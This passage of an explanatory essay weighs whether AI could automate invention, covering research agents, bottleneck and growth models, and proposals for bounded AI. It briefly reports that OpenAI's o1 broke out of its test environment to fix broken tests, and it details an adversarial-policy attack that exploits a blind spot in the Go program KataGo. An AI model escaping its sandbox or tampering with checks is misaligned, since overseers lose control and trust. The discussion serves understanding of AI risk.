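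The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original authors rejected both results.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. The agents also used models older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, this kind of test bears most directly on inventing, because the agents had to decide which experiments would answer the question and when the evidence was good enough. They had no equivalent of Lean, which Astra used in the Erdős benchmark to check whether it had finished.

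The four questions give the following answers for the main cases:

| Case | Was it new? | Did it work? | Who chose the problem? | Who checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Yes, among methods that can be nested | Yes | People, who also wrote the score | Computers and mathematicians |
| GPT-6 Astra's Erdős solutions | Yes, though the ideas may be less so | Yes | Bloom, mostly from Erdős's questions | Lean |
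| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Some were | Some did; others await checking | People, at least for the Erdős problems | Lean for many; experts for the rest |
| The ART enzyme system | Disputed | The repeats seem active, but their function is unknown | People chose the enzyme family, agents the candidates | Anthropic's own laboratory |
| Claude's protein binders | Yes, according to Anthropic | Some did, according to Anthropic | People | Laboratory tests that Anthropic reported |
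| Kirgis and colleagues' two questions | No accepted answer | The engineering did; the research didn't | The papers' authors | The papers' authors |

AI systems have produced new things that work, and the strongest cases are those that a computer can check. That may partly reflect where people have looked, since a correct proof is easier to confirm than a useful idea. But Kirgis and colleagues looked beyond easily checked results, and the agents failed. Who chooses the problem has changed least. The ART search is the only case in which agents had much influence over what to pursue, and people had still directed them to a particular family of enzymes.

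### The Einstein test

Hassabis's test is whether a system could arrive at relativity by itself. Developers would train a model only on what people knew before the theory. Relativity would then be new to the model, although physicists already know the theory and have checked it.

He has named both 1901 and 1911 as the cutoff, and the two dates would make very different tests. Einstein published special relativity, his theory of space, time and motion, in 1905. Texts from before 1901 contain several of the clues. Experimenters had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the "ether" that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz had suggested that moving objects shrink, and Henri Poincaré had questioned whether two distant events can be simultaneous in any absolute sense. With the 1901 cutoff, the model would have to connect these clues to arrive at the theory.

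With a 1911 cutoff, a model's training data would include special relativity. The model would still have to discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915, but the data would include some of the groundwork for that too. By 1911, Einstein had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and had predicted that gravity bends light. He still lacked the mathematics, which had been published years before, and his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it in 1912. A model trained on all the mathematics of the time might make that connection more easily than Einstein did.

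A few people have trained models on old texts, though mostly for other purposes. A group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth built Ranke-4B, a family of models for studying how people in the past thought and wrote. Its earliest cutoff is 1913, which would suit a test on general relativity, but its models have 4 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. A hobby project called TimeCapsuleLLM uses London texts from 1800 to 1875, which predate most of the clues to general relativity.

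Much less text survives from before 1901 than developers now use to train a leading model, so a failure on this test would be hard to interpret. The model might fail because it had too little training data to reason well about anything, not because models can't make conceptual advances. A success would be more informative, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data.

It is hard to rule out leaks of later knowledge into a model meant to learn only from old texts. A library may list a physics book under 1899 when the scanned copy is a reprint with a preface from 1950. Developers also usually train a model further on example conversations so that it answers questions helpfully, and modern people or AI systems write those examples. Testers could check for leaks by asking the model about the First World War, but the training data could contain a sentence about relativity and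 nothing about the war.

The question put to the model can also reveal part of the answer. "What would follow if light had the same speed for every observer?" contains one of the two principles from which Einstein derived special relativity. Even asking the model to reconcile the physics of light with the physics of motion would tell it which of the many puzzles of 1901 was important, and choosing that puzzle was part of Einstein's achievement. A stricter test would be to ask the model only what was wrong with physics.

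Suppose the model then produced ten thousand theories and one of them resembled relativity. Picking it out by that resemblance would require knowledge that nobody had in 1901, so the model should have to choose its own best theory and defend it. For general relativity, it could use a test that Einstein used. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A model that derived the missing 43 seconds would have strong evidence for its theory without relying on later discoveries.

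Open problems avoid leaks more simply, because nobody has an answer to leak. But the Erdős problems are already stated, while in the Einstein test the model might have to discover that there was a problem.

### A game as good as Go

Ludi, a program Cameron Browne wrote in the 2000s, has already met a modest version of Hassabis's other standard, inventing a game as good as Go. It combined rules from existing board games into new games, played them against itself and scored them. One of these games, Yavalath, went on sale. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. A player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row without a fourth.

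Ludi's loop resembles AlphaEvolve's but didn't use a language model. Ludi could measure features of a game such as how often it ended in a draw and how long the outcome stayed uncertain. Browne had also asked people to rate games, to find out which measurements correlated with their ratings. Yavalath, one of Ludi's games, was new and worked well enough for people to play. It was much less deep than Go, and Ludi could only design board games of this kind.

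A current system could propose many more kinds of game, and a program like AlphaZero could learn each one to see whether there was always more to master, which might give a useful score for depth. Elegance would be much harder to score, and a system that optimised a poor substitute for it could produce games that score well without being elegant. People have played Go for more than two thousand years and were still learning new moves from AlphaGo in 2016, so if an AI had already invented a game as good, people might not know it yet.

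## What would still limit invention if thinking were automated?

A machine might design a vaccine in a minute, but finding out whether it protects people for five years would still take five years. A step like this, which nobody can speed up and sets the pace of the whole process, is called a bottleneck.

Carl Benedikt Frey, a historian and economist at Oxford University, thinks bottlenecks are one reason to reject Good's claim about the last invention. In *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, a March 2026 essay in Arab News, he doesn't think Good's conclusion follows even if future systems learn, experiment and find genuinely new solutions.

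### Frey's case

Frey compares discovery to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger had world-class engines and software, but it broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold. Similarly, an AGI might greatly speed up early medical research without helping patients, because drugs would still have to get through clinical trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. Frey expects people to move to these remaining steps, where judgement and practical know-how matter.

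He also thinks it is a mistake to compare AGI with people working alone. To make people unnecessary, an AGI would have to outperform people who use AGI. If people and machines miss different things, the two together will keep outperforming either one.

Frey's last objection is that much of the knowledge behind an invention is local and unwritten. Henry Ford's way of organising production mattered more than the design of the Model T. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union came to study his factories because no blueprint contained what the workers knew. Toyota's methods were hard to copy for the same reason. Frey doubts that workers would share what they know if cameras and microphones recorded everything, and he thinks European privacy law would get in the way of such recording.

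Frey's essay doesn't separate the claim that AGI would make invention very fast from Good's claim that people would no longer need to invent. A nurse who gives the injections in a vaccine trial may be the bottleneck, but she isn't inventing the vaccine. If work like hers slows everything down, the first claim is wrong, but Good's may still be right. Mass production and approval are part of bringing an invention into use, but trials are part of inventing it, because without them nobody knows whether the vaccine works.

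### How much faster would a project run?

Bottlenecks limit how much automated thinking can speed up a project. Suppose a vaccine takes ten years to develop, and eight of those years are spent on work that a machine could do by thinking. If the machine did that work instantly, the project would take two years, making it 5 times faster. If thinking took up 95% of the ten years instead, the project would take six months, making it 20 times faster.

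If the machine affects a share s of the original time and does that part k times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k).

| Share of the time affected | Machine is 10 times faster | Machine is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

When automated thinking takes almost no time, automating the last few per cent of a project's work matters most. Raising the automated share from 95% to 99% makes the project five times as fast if the machine is instantaneous, but only about a third faster if the machine is ten times as fast as people.

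Thinking probably takes much less than 80% of the time in vaccine development. If thinking took four years of a ten-year project, automating all of it would make the project only 1.7 times faster. Software is at the other extreme, because a program can often test another program in seconds.

The calculation applies to one project at a time. If each vaccine needs a two-year trial, people could still test a hundred vaccines in the same two years. They would need a hundred times as many volunteers and nurses, so the number of people available would then be the limit.

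### Could the machine work on the bottlenecks?

The best reply to the weakest-link argument is that an AGI could also work on the slow steps. Once trials became the slowest step, it might use simulations, build robots or design better experiments to speed them up.

Roof tiles show how far physical testing can be sped up. A freezer can put a tile through four freezes and thaws a day, or fifty in about two weeks, so testing doesn't have to wait for winter. This eliminates most of the bad designs, but the freezer doesn't reproduce moss, wind or roofers' boots, so somebody still has to test some tiles on a real roof.

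Better design can shorten medical trials too. Suppose 1% of unvaccinated people catch a disease each year, and the testers need to see about 100 cases among them. They could follow 10,000 unvaccinated people for a year, or 40,000 for three months. They could also deliberately infect a small number of volunteers, if the disease is mild enough and the authorities allow it. But they still wouldn't know whether protection lasts five years. To find out sooner, they would need an early measurement, such as antibody level, that is known to predict later protection, and someone has to wait the five years at least once to establish that it does.

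Simulation is also limited by existing knowledge. A simulated patient behaves according to what the programmer or the AI already knows about the body, so an unknown side effect won't show up. Robots can work through the night, but they can't shorten the roughly three weeks of a mouse pregnancy.

Other bottlenecks depend on people's decisions. Engineers advised against launching Challenger in such cold weather, but managers overruled them. A more intelligent adviser might have been more persuasive, but the managers would still have made the decision.

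### The Go programs with a blind spot

Frey illustrates complementary blind spots with the game of Go. He says researchers showed in 2023 that an amateur with modest computing skill could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions.

A machine deserves more of the credit in the original study, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played KataGo repeatedly and could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until a move before the capture.

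The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting stronger than any human player. The attacker was bad at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, then learned the trick from records of the attacker's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the trick against several top programs.

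A person did beat KataGo, but with a strategy that another program had found. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the professionals and enthusiasts who used it had exploited the weakness before. This is good evidence that a superhuman system can have serious blind spots, but weaker evidence that people will be the ones to find them.

The weakness has also been hard to repair. After KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, the original attacker almost stopped winning. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against one patched version. In the follow-up study *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a newer attacker won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched far more deeply than it needs to beat any human.

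A Go opponent deliberately looks for weaknesses, but most of an inventor's problems, such as keeping roof tiles from cracking in winter, involve no such opponent. A virus that evolves to escape a vaccine is more like a Go opponent, so an AGI's blind spots might do more harm in medicine than in roofing.

### Does AGI have to beat people who use AGI?

A team that includes an AGI can always accept the AGI's answer, so an ideal team would never do worse than the AGI alone. To replace the team, the AGI only has to match it. Real teams can do worse than the AGI alone, because people sometimes overrule its correct answers.

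Chess suggests that the human contribution can shrink to nothing. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted chess played by teams of people and computers, and for some years these teams were better than computers alone. Today it isn't clear that a human partner adds anything. But chess has fixed rules and a quick result, so people may stay useful longer in fields where success is hard to define.

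Good's claim is also about what people need to do. If an AGI could invent a working vaccine alone, people wouldn't need to help, even if their help would make the vaccine slightly better. Their help would be necessary if neither could find a vaccine without the other. Frey shows that such cases are possible, but he gives no example of an invention that would require both people and an AGI.

Frey adds that somebody has to take responsibility for the result, and he doubts that people can automate responsibility along with thinking. That is a good reason to expect a person to sign off on a vaccine, but that person doesn't have to be an inventor, just as regulators aren't today.

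### Know-how that nobody has written down

Frey is right that no blueprint contains everything a factory needs, but his examples also show that outsiders can learn some of what is missing. Delegations visited Ford's factories because they expected to learn something they could use at home, and Toyota's system was difficult but not impossible to copy.

An AGI could learn unwritten know-how as a new employee does, by working in the factory, asking questions and making mistakes. The Go program KataGo already judges ordinary positions with know-how that nobody wrote down. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself, and it could play millions of games because each one cost almost nothing. A vaccine factory can't afford to spoil a million batches, so an AGI would have to learn there from far fewer mistakes.

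Copying could partly make up for this. Once one AGI had learned why a particular machine jams on humid days, its owners could give that knowledge to every other copy without sending people between sites. This would require the AGI to retain what it learns on the job, which is the ability current models most clearly lack. The knowledge may also not help at another factory, where the machines may be different and jam for other reasons.

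The AGI could also reduce the need for unwritten know-how by designing processes that depend less on it. Some inventions are valuable because they do this. A vaccine that nurses can store in any cupboard, for example, needs fewer skilled people along the way than one that spoils if somebody mishandles the cool box.

Frey's point seems strongest for a system that has access only to text. It is much weaker for one that can work in a factory for years, but that system would learn only as fast as the factory runs.

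### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Even where testing is quick, good ideas may run short. Economists treat new ideas as the output of research, much as cars are the output of a factory. In simplified form, the formula that Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use is:

g = R ÷ A^(1 − φ)

- g is the growth rate of ideas, meaning this year's new ideas as a fraction of the existing stock.
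- A is the stock of ideas, measured by how much each worker can produce with them.
- R is research effort, from people and machines together.
- φ (phi) is the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones. If it is above 0, old ideas help researchers find new ones. If it is below 0, earlier researchers have already taken the easy ones.

Suppose φ is 0 and research effort stays the same while the stock of ideas doubles. Researchers add as many ideas each year as before, but the stock is twice as large, so its growth rate halves. If φ is −1, the growth rate falls to a quarter of its earlier level. It stays constant only if φ is 1.

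Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research effort was rising and results per researcher were falling across the industries, products and firms they studied. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

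This is a smaller obstacle to AI-driven invention than it sounds, because the growth per doubling is modest. If about twenty doublings separate the two dates, each one took roughly 16% more researchers than the one before, since 1.16^20 is about 19. If chips did all the research, and did twice as much of it after each doubling, progress would speed up, because the research needed would grow by a factor of only 1.16 per doubling, far below the break-even factor of two in the reply to Thorstad. But it is uncertain whether chips could do all the research.

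Results per researcher might also be falling for another reason. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. This could be because new ideas have become harder to find, but it could also be because firms are slow to use the ideas inventors have already found. An AGI that produced more ideas would help if ideas are hard to find, but would do little if firms are slow to use them.

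### Weitzman's combinations

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Every new idea can combine with all the others, so the number of possible ideas grows very rapidly. The ultimate limit in his model is people's capacity to turn so many possible ideas into usable ones.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) compares ideas to recipes. If each ingredient can be included or left out, ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes and twenty allow over a million. Most of them are bad. The economist George Akerlof is said to have compared most combinations to chicken ice cream when an early seminar discussed such calculations.

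Jones then combines this view with the finding that ideas get harder to find. Suppose someone tries every recipe and keeps the best, and that recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, so very good recipes are very rare. Going from ten ingredients to twenty raises the number of possible recipes from about a thousand to about a million. Trying them all takes a thousand times as much tasting, but the best recipe is only about twice as good.

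Weitzman's limit is partly a limit on thinking and partly a limit on testing, and AGI would remove only the first part. Much would therefore depend on whether an AGI could judge ideas without testing them. If it could tell by thinking that chicken ice cream is a bad idea, it could discard most combinations with almost no effort, and having many possible ideas would be an advantage. If it had to make and taste each dish, more ideas would only add to the number waiting to be tested.

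### What happens when machines take over research tasks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones divide research into tasks and ask what happens as machines take over more of them. They concentrate on the case in which every task is essential, so no amount of data analysis can make up for a missing experiment.

| What machines take over | Effect on ideas in the long run |
|---|---|
| Some tasks, once | A one-off gain, after which growth returns to its old rate if φ is below 1 |
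| A constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year | A permanently higher growth rate, but no explosion |
| Every task, with φ above 0 | Growth explodes |
| Every task, with φ below 0 | Growth slows down as ideas get harder to find |

The result in the second row holds even though people still do some of the work, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

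A formula from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, helps to show how this works. It combines the output Yᵢ of each task into total output Y:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)), summed over every task i

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is a "weak link", so the scarcest task limits total output even if all the others become infinitely productive.

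If σ is 1/2, the formula simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). This is the project calculation again, with 1/Yᵢ as the time each step takes. Five tasks with an output of 1 each give a total output of 1/5. If a machine makes four of them infinitely productive, the total rises fivefold, to 1.

But if one person was doing each task, four people now have nothing to do. If they can all help with the fifth task, its output rises to 5 and total output rises to 25 times its starting level. Five people can interview trial volunteers five times as fast as one can, but they still can't find out in one year whether immunity lasts for five. A shortage of people is therefore much easier to overcome than a necessary wait.

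The results also depend on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Young that the elasticity between capital and labour is about 0.4 to 0.5. This is consistent with weak links, though the figure for research tasks could be different. If σ were 1, growth could explode even if people still did some tasks. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and growth explodes if φ is 1/2 and new ideas raise output strongly enough.

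Full automation would leave two other limits, one of which is the supply of ideas. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and point out that AI might improve the fishermen but "wouldn't change what is in the pond". They allow that AI could overcome a different difficulty, the growing amount that human researchers have to learn before they can contribute anything new.

The other limit is the laws of nature. Computers became over 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants improved only modestly. However intelligent its designer, a power plant that runs on steam at 600 °C and releases its waste heat at 25 °C can't turn more than about 66% of the heat into work. An inventor can avoid that limit by generating power without steam, for example with solar panels, but these have limits of their own.

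Aghion and his co-authors also model what could happen if a superintelligence worked on the bottlenecks. In one version, its growing intelligence speeds up invention in physical tasks too, and output explodes. In another, physical productivity has a fixed maximum, and output doesn't explode however intelligent the machine becomes. Each result follows from an assumption about physical tasks, so the mathematics can't establish which version is right.

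Generating ideas faster could even slow invention down. Suppose machines come up with the ideas, but people still have to pay for a slow second step, such as testing. A company may not fund a two-year trial of a vaccine if a machine is likely to propose a better one next month. If every company reasoned this way, nobody would finish a vaccine.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Charles Jones has become the best-known advocate of the weak-link view, although he expects AI to be extremely important. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He also observes that we have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. He thinks growth will speed up substantially only when machines have taken over the vast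 majority of the weak links. The dangers could come sooner, because someone who wants to do harm only has to break one link.

He and Christopher Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks in US private business had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the growth depended on using machines for more tasks, not just on better machines for the same tasks.

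In a simulation where AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second simulation, where AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This acceleration happens only when machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output.

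These figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when machines took over each task, a step they call "heroic". Other accounts of their work give different dates. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. A summary of Jones and Tonetti's talk at Markus’ Academy mentions a delay of 75 years. Some of the difference probably comes from different scenarios and drafts, but it is still a reason not to rely much on any single date.

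Critics think the scenarios are too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% on the grounds that automation will come earlier. An economy doubles in about 28 years at 2.5% annual growth, in under six years at 13%, and in under three at 30%.

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called explosive growth "hard to avoid" even under conservative assumptions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that they assume new ideas can fully offset the diminishing returns from adding more machines. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts of much slower growth. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied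 with an estimate of 0.7.

Most of these disagreements are about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks and how much those tasks matter. A faster language model or a higher score on a reasoning test wouldn't settle either question.

### Telling a temporary bottleneck from a lasting one

A bottleneck's share of the total time is a poor guide to how long the bottleneck will last. If designing a vaccine goes from taking eight years to taking a day, and trials still take two years, their share rises from 20% to almost 100%, although the trials haven't changed. The number of years trials take is a more useful measure, if it is compared across similar vaccines held to the same safety standard. A steady fall in that number would suggest that the bottleneck is temporary. If it stayed flat for a decade while people and AI systems tried hard to reduce it, the bottleneck would seem likely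 to last.

It also helps to know whether spending more money on the slow step speeds it up. If twice as many nurses and laboratories let twice as many vaccines through, the problem is a shortage, and robots might relieve it. If the extra money makes no difference, the delay probably comes from biology or from the rules. Comparing countries with different rules could show which.

Researchers could test simulations by publishing their predictions before each vaccine trial and counting how many turn out right. A rising success rate on new kinds of vaccine would show that thinking was starting to replace testing. Success on familiar kinds wouldn't show much, because the simulation could be relying on results from earlier trials.

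Progress should be measured by the number of inventions that work. Counting papers or projects would be misleading, because a thousand extra designs that nobody tests would look like progress. Frey told the World Economic Forum, in *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity*, that academics have used AI to take on more projects instead of going deeper into one.

His claim about people who use AGI should be tested directly. Judges could give the same problems to AI systems alone and to teams of people and AI, then assess the results without knowing who produced them. The test should be repeated as the systems improve to see how the gap changes. In chess, that gap closed. Another measure, suggested by the Go studies, is how much computing it takes to find the next blind spot after each repair. Wang and colleagues found that beating the patched KataGo took more computing than beating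 the original. If that amount kept rising, the blind spots would be closing, even if slowly.

A company could also measure how much unwritten know-how matters. It could have one AI-run factory start from documents alone and another start after the AI had worked alongside experienced staff, then record how long each took to make reliable vaccine. If both took equally long, the documents contained the necessary knowledge. If the factory that relied on documents never caught up, Frey would be right that some of the knowledge has to come from people.

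## Could we have the inventions without a general inventor?

AlphaFold helps people design proteins, and people don't worry that it will also learn to break into computers. People who want vaccines and better roof tiles could perhaps build a separate system for each kind of problem, or a single system that explains things and leaves people to act. Several researchers have proposed such alternatives, mostly because they think a general inventor would be dangerous.

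### Why generality changes the danger

A system that only designs vaccine proteins can do harm in only one field. It might propose a protein that causes an allergic reaction, but regulators already know to test for that. A general system asked to reduce the number of reported illnesses in a district could design a better vaccine, but it could also frighten people away from the clinic or alter the clinic's records. Nobody can test for every such method in advance, because people build a general system to find methods they haven't thought of.

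The harm could come from the system's users. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, imagines the same AGI obeying its users in two organisations. In a research hospital, it analyses patient data, reads every new medical paper and manages clinical trials. In a crime syndicate, it hacks, impersonates and blackmails thousands of victims while designing new ways to make money.

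The harm could also come from goals that nobody meant the system to have, which is the danger behind Good's condition that the machine be docile. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about superintelligence, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. That did no great damage, but a chess program that can only output moves couldn't have done it.

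People can misuse narrow tools too. A program that predicts which substances are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, and someone else could use the same predictions to find poisons. But whoever supervises such a program at least knows what kind of misuse to look for.

### Bostrom's urn

Invention can be dangerous even if the inventor is perfectly obedient. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and they can't put a drawn ball back.

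Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, so only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Governments could hardly have banned all three, and anyone who wanted to destroy a city might have been able to.

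The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four ways it could happen:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
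|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for a few individuals | The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by doing enormous harm | A nuclear first strike that the other side can't answer |
| 2b | Very many people gain by each doing a little harm | Global warming several times as severe as the real one |
| 0 | A hidden risk causes a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

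An obedient AGI doesn't prevent any of these. It could give a recipe for the easy bomb to the first person who asks, or overlook the hidden risk as its users did. American scientists calculated in 1954 that their Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the reaction.

Faster invention leaves less time to prepare for a black ball. Suppose that one invention in a million is a black ball. If people make 10,000 inventions a year, they would draw a black ball about once a century. If machines make a million a year, they would draw one about once a year. Both take a million inventions on average, but a treaty that takes twenty years to negotiate would usually be ready before the first black ball at the human rate and almost never at the machine rate.

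Machines would also produce protective inventions faster, so the order in which inventions arrive matters as well as the pace. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He rejects a general halt to invention, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe. He leaves open whether there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invented it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that there isn't.

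Narrow systems seem well suited to this policy, because a government could pay for a system that designs vaccines without also getting one that designs weapons. But Bostrom adds that elastic bands may connect some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. Even a narrow system that learns how to make a vaccine work against every variant of a virus may also have learned how a virus could escape a vaccine.

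### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes automating research without building a single machine that does all of it. He calls the result comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a bounded task with limited resources and time. His standard example is a translation system, which might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but uses that knowledge only to turn one text into another and then stops.

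One of his examples is medical research. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody would sensibly treat "cure cancer" as one task for one machine, since medical research already consists of many tasks that call for different abilities. Applied to the vaccine that needs no refrigeration, his approach might work like this:

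1. One service finds out what the clinics need, and asks questions when a request is vague.
2. Several competing services propose new proteins.
3. Other services look for faults in those proposals and describe what each would mean for patients.
4. People decide which proposals to test, and planning services arrange the tests.
5. A monitoring service collects reports from the clinics and passes any failures back to the designers.

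If the project needs an ability that no service has, such as predicting the temperature at which a protein falls apart, a development service builds and tests a new service that has it. Drexler expects AI research to work the same way. Some services would search for better learning algorithms while others designed chips or tests, and together they could improve AI as quickly as in Good's intelligence explosion, without any one system rewriting itself.

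He sees several safety advantages. People can test each part separately, control what information it receives and keep it from changing once it works. They can also have independent systems criticise one another's proposals. He argues that the more strongly developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the less it can do anything else, so its components will have no spare capacity for planning to take over the world.

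That last argument is weaker than the others. Optimisation removes whatever doesn't help the score, but breaking out of a test environment may help it. It also matters who defines the boundary. Predicting a protein's shape is a task with an obvious end, but an instruction to keep a vaccine working could justify almost any action for as long as the system runs.

AI has also developed differently than in Drexler's report, which describes researchers combining relatively narrow systems into broader ones. Today one language model can fill all five roles in the vaccine project. This doesn't refute Drexler, because he allows a service to have very broad knowledge, and a company can still give each copy of the model one bounded job. But it weakens the safety case, because a designer and a critic that are copies of the same model may share blind spots, and each copy's limits come from the software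 around it instead of from a lack of ability.

Drexler warns that the AI services he describes could help people with bad intentions, and that a group of services might start to behave like an agent even if nobody designed it to. He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre's proposal is less about how to organise research than about what to leave out. He would avoid putting high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence into the same system. Any two might be acceptable, and many useful systems have only one or two. The following placements are rough:

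| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High in its field |
| A self-driving car | High | Low | High in its field |
| An assistant that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| A full AGI | High | High | High |

Keep the Future Human defines full AGI, the last row, as a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks by itself, at or beyond the level of top experts. The same chapter calls the kind of system he prefers "Tool AI", which supports human decisions and stays under guaranteed control. Tool AI may include general-purpose models at an ordinary human level, as well as competent but narrow agents.

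Under this proposal, people could still have most of the inventions discussed so far. AlphaFold would remain legal, and so would a very able assistant that suggests changes to a protein. People would give up the machine that detects the illnesses in one district, sends a nurse to check the refrigerator and changes the project's goal by itself, so a person would have to do that work.

Limiting autonomy is difficult because it is the easiest of the three properties to add. In a weekend, a programmer can connect a question-answering assistant to a laboratory's ordering system and let it act on its own answers, but nobody can turn AlphaFold into a general system in that time. A limit on autonomy therefore has to cover what people do with a model after its release, which is much harder to supervise than how a company trains it. The properties also come in degrees, as the chapter acknowledges,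 so someone would have to decide how much of each to allow.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to build AI that is general and intelligent but has no goals. His Scientist AI would explain and predict without trying to bring anything about. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would give estimates of their uncertainty, so that the system wouldn't present a single theory as the truth.

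For the vaccine, a chemist could ask how likely a protein is to keep its shape for six months at 40 °C. The system might answer 30% and explain that one loop will probably come loose. It would give the same answer even if the chemist's company were about to go bankrupt, because it has no stake in what she does next.

A prediction about a protein isn't an invention, since somebody still has to come up with the protein. But a simple program could generate 10,000 variants, run the predictive model on each and keep the best ten. Together the two programs would do much of an inventor's work, similar to the way AlphaEvolve does with its scoring function. People would then decide which of the ten to make.

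The arrangement becomes riskier if people ask for plans instead of predictions. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, explains why with the example of someone who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the cleverest thing they own, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out. A user who follows this advice ends up with an agent, even though the tool answered honestly and didn't try to gain power.

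Bengio also suggests using a Scientist AI to check the proposals of other systems, by estimating the chance that an action will do harm and blocking it if the chance is too high. This check would be useful even if companies built agents anyway. But it would work only as well as its predictions, and there is the least experience to base predictions on when a proposal is most inventive.

### Would bounded tools lose to agents?

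All three proposals face the objection that less restricted systems will work better, so somebody will build them. The independent writer Gwern Branwen makes the best-known version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, claiming that agents will beat tools economically and intellectually.

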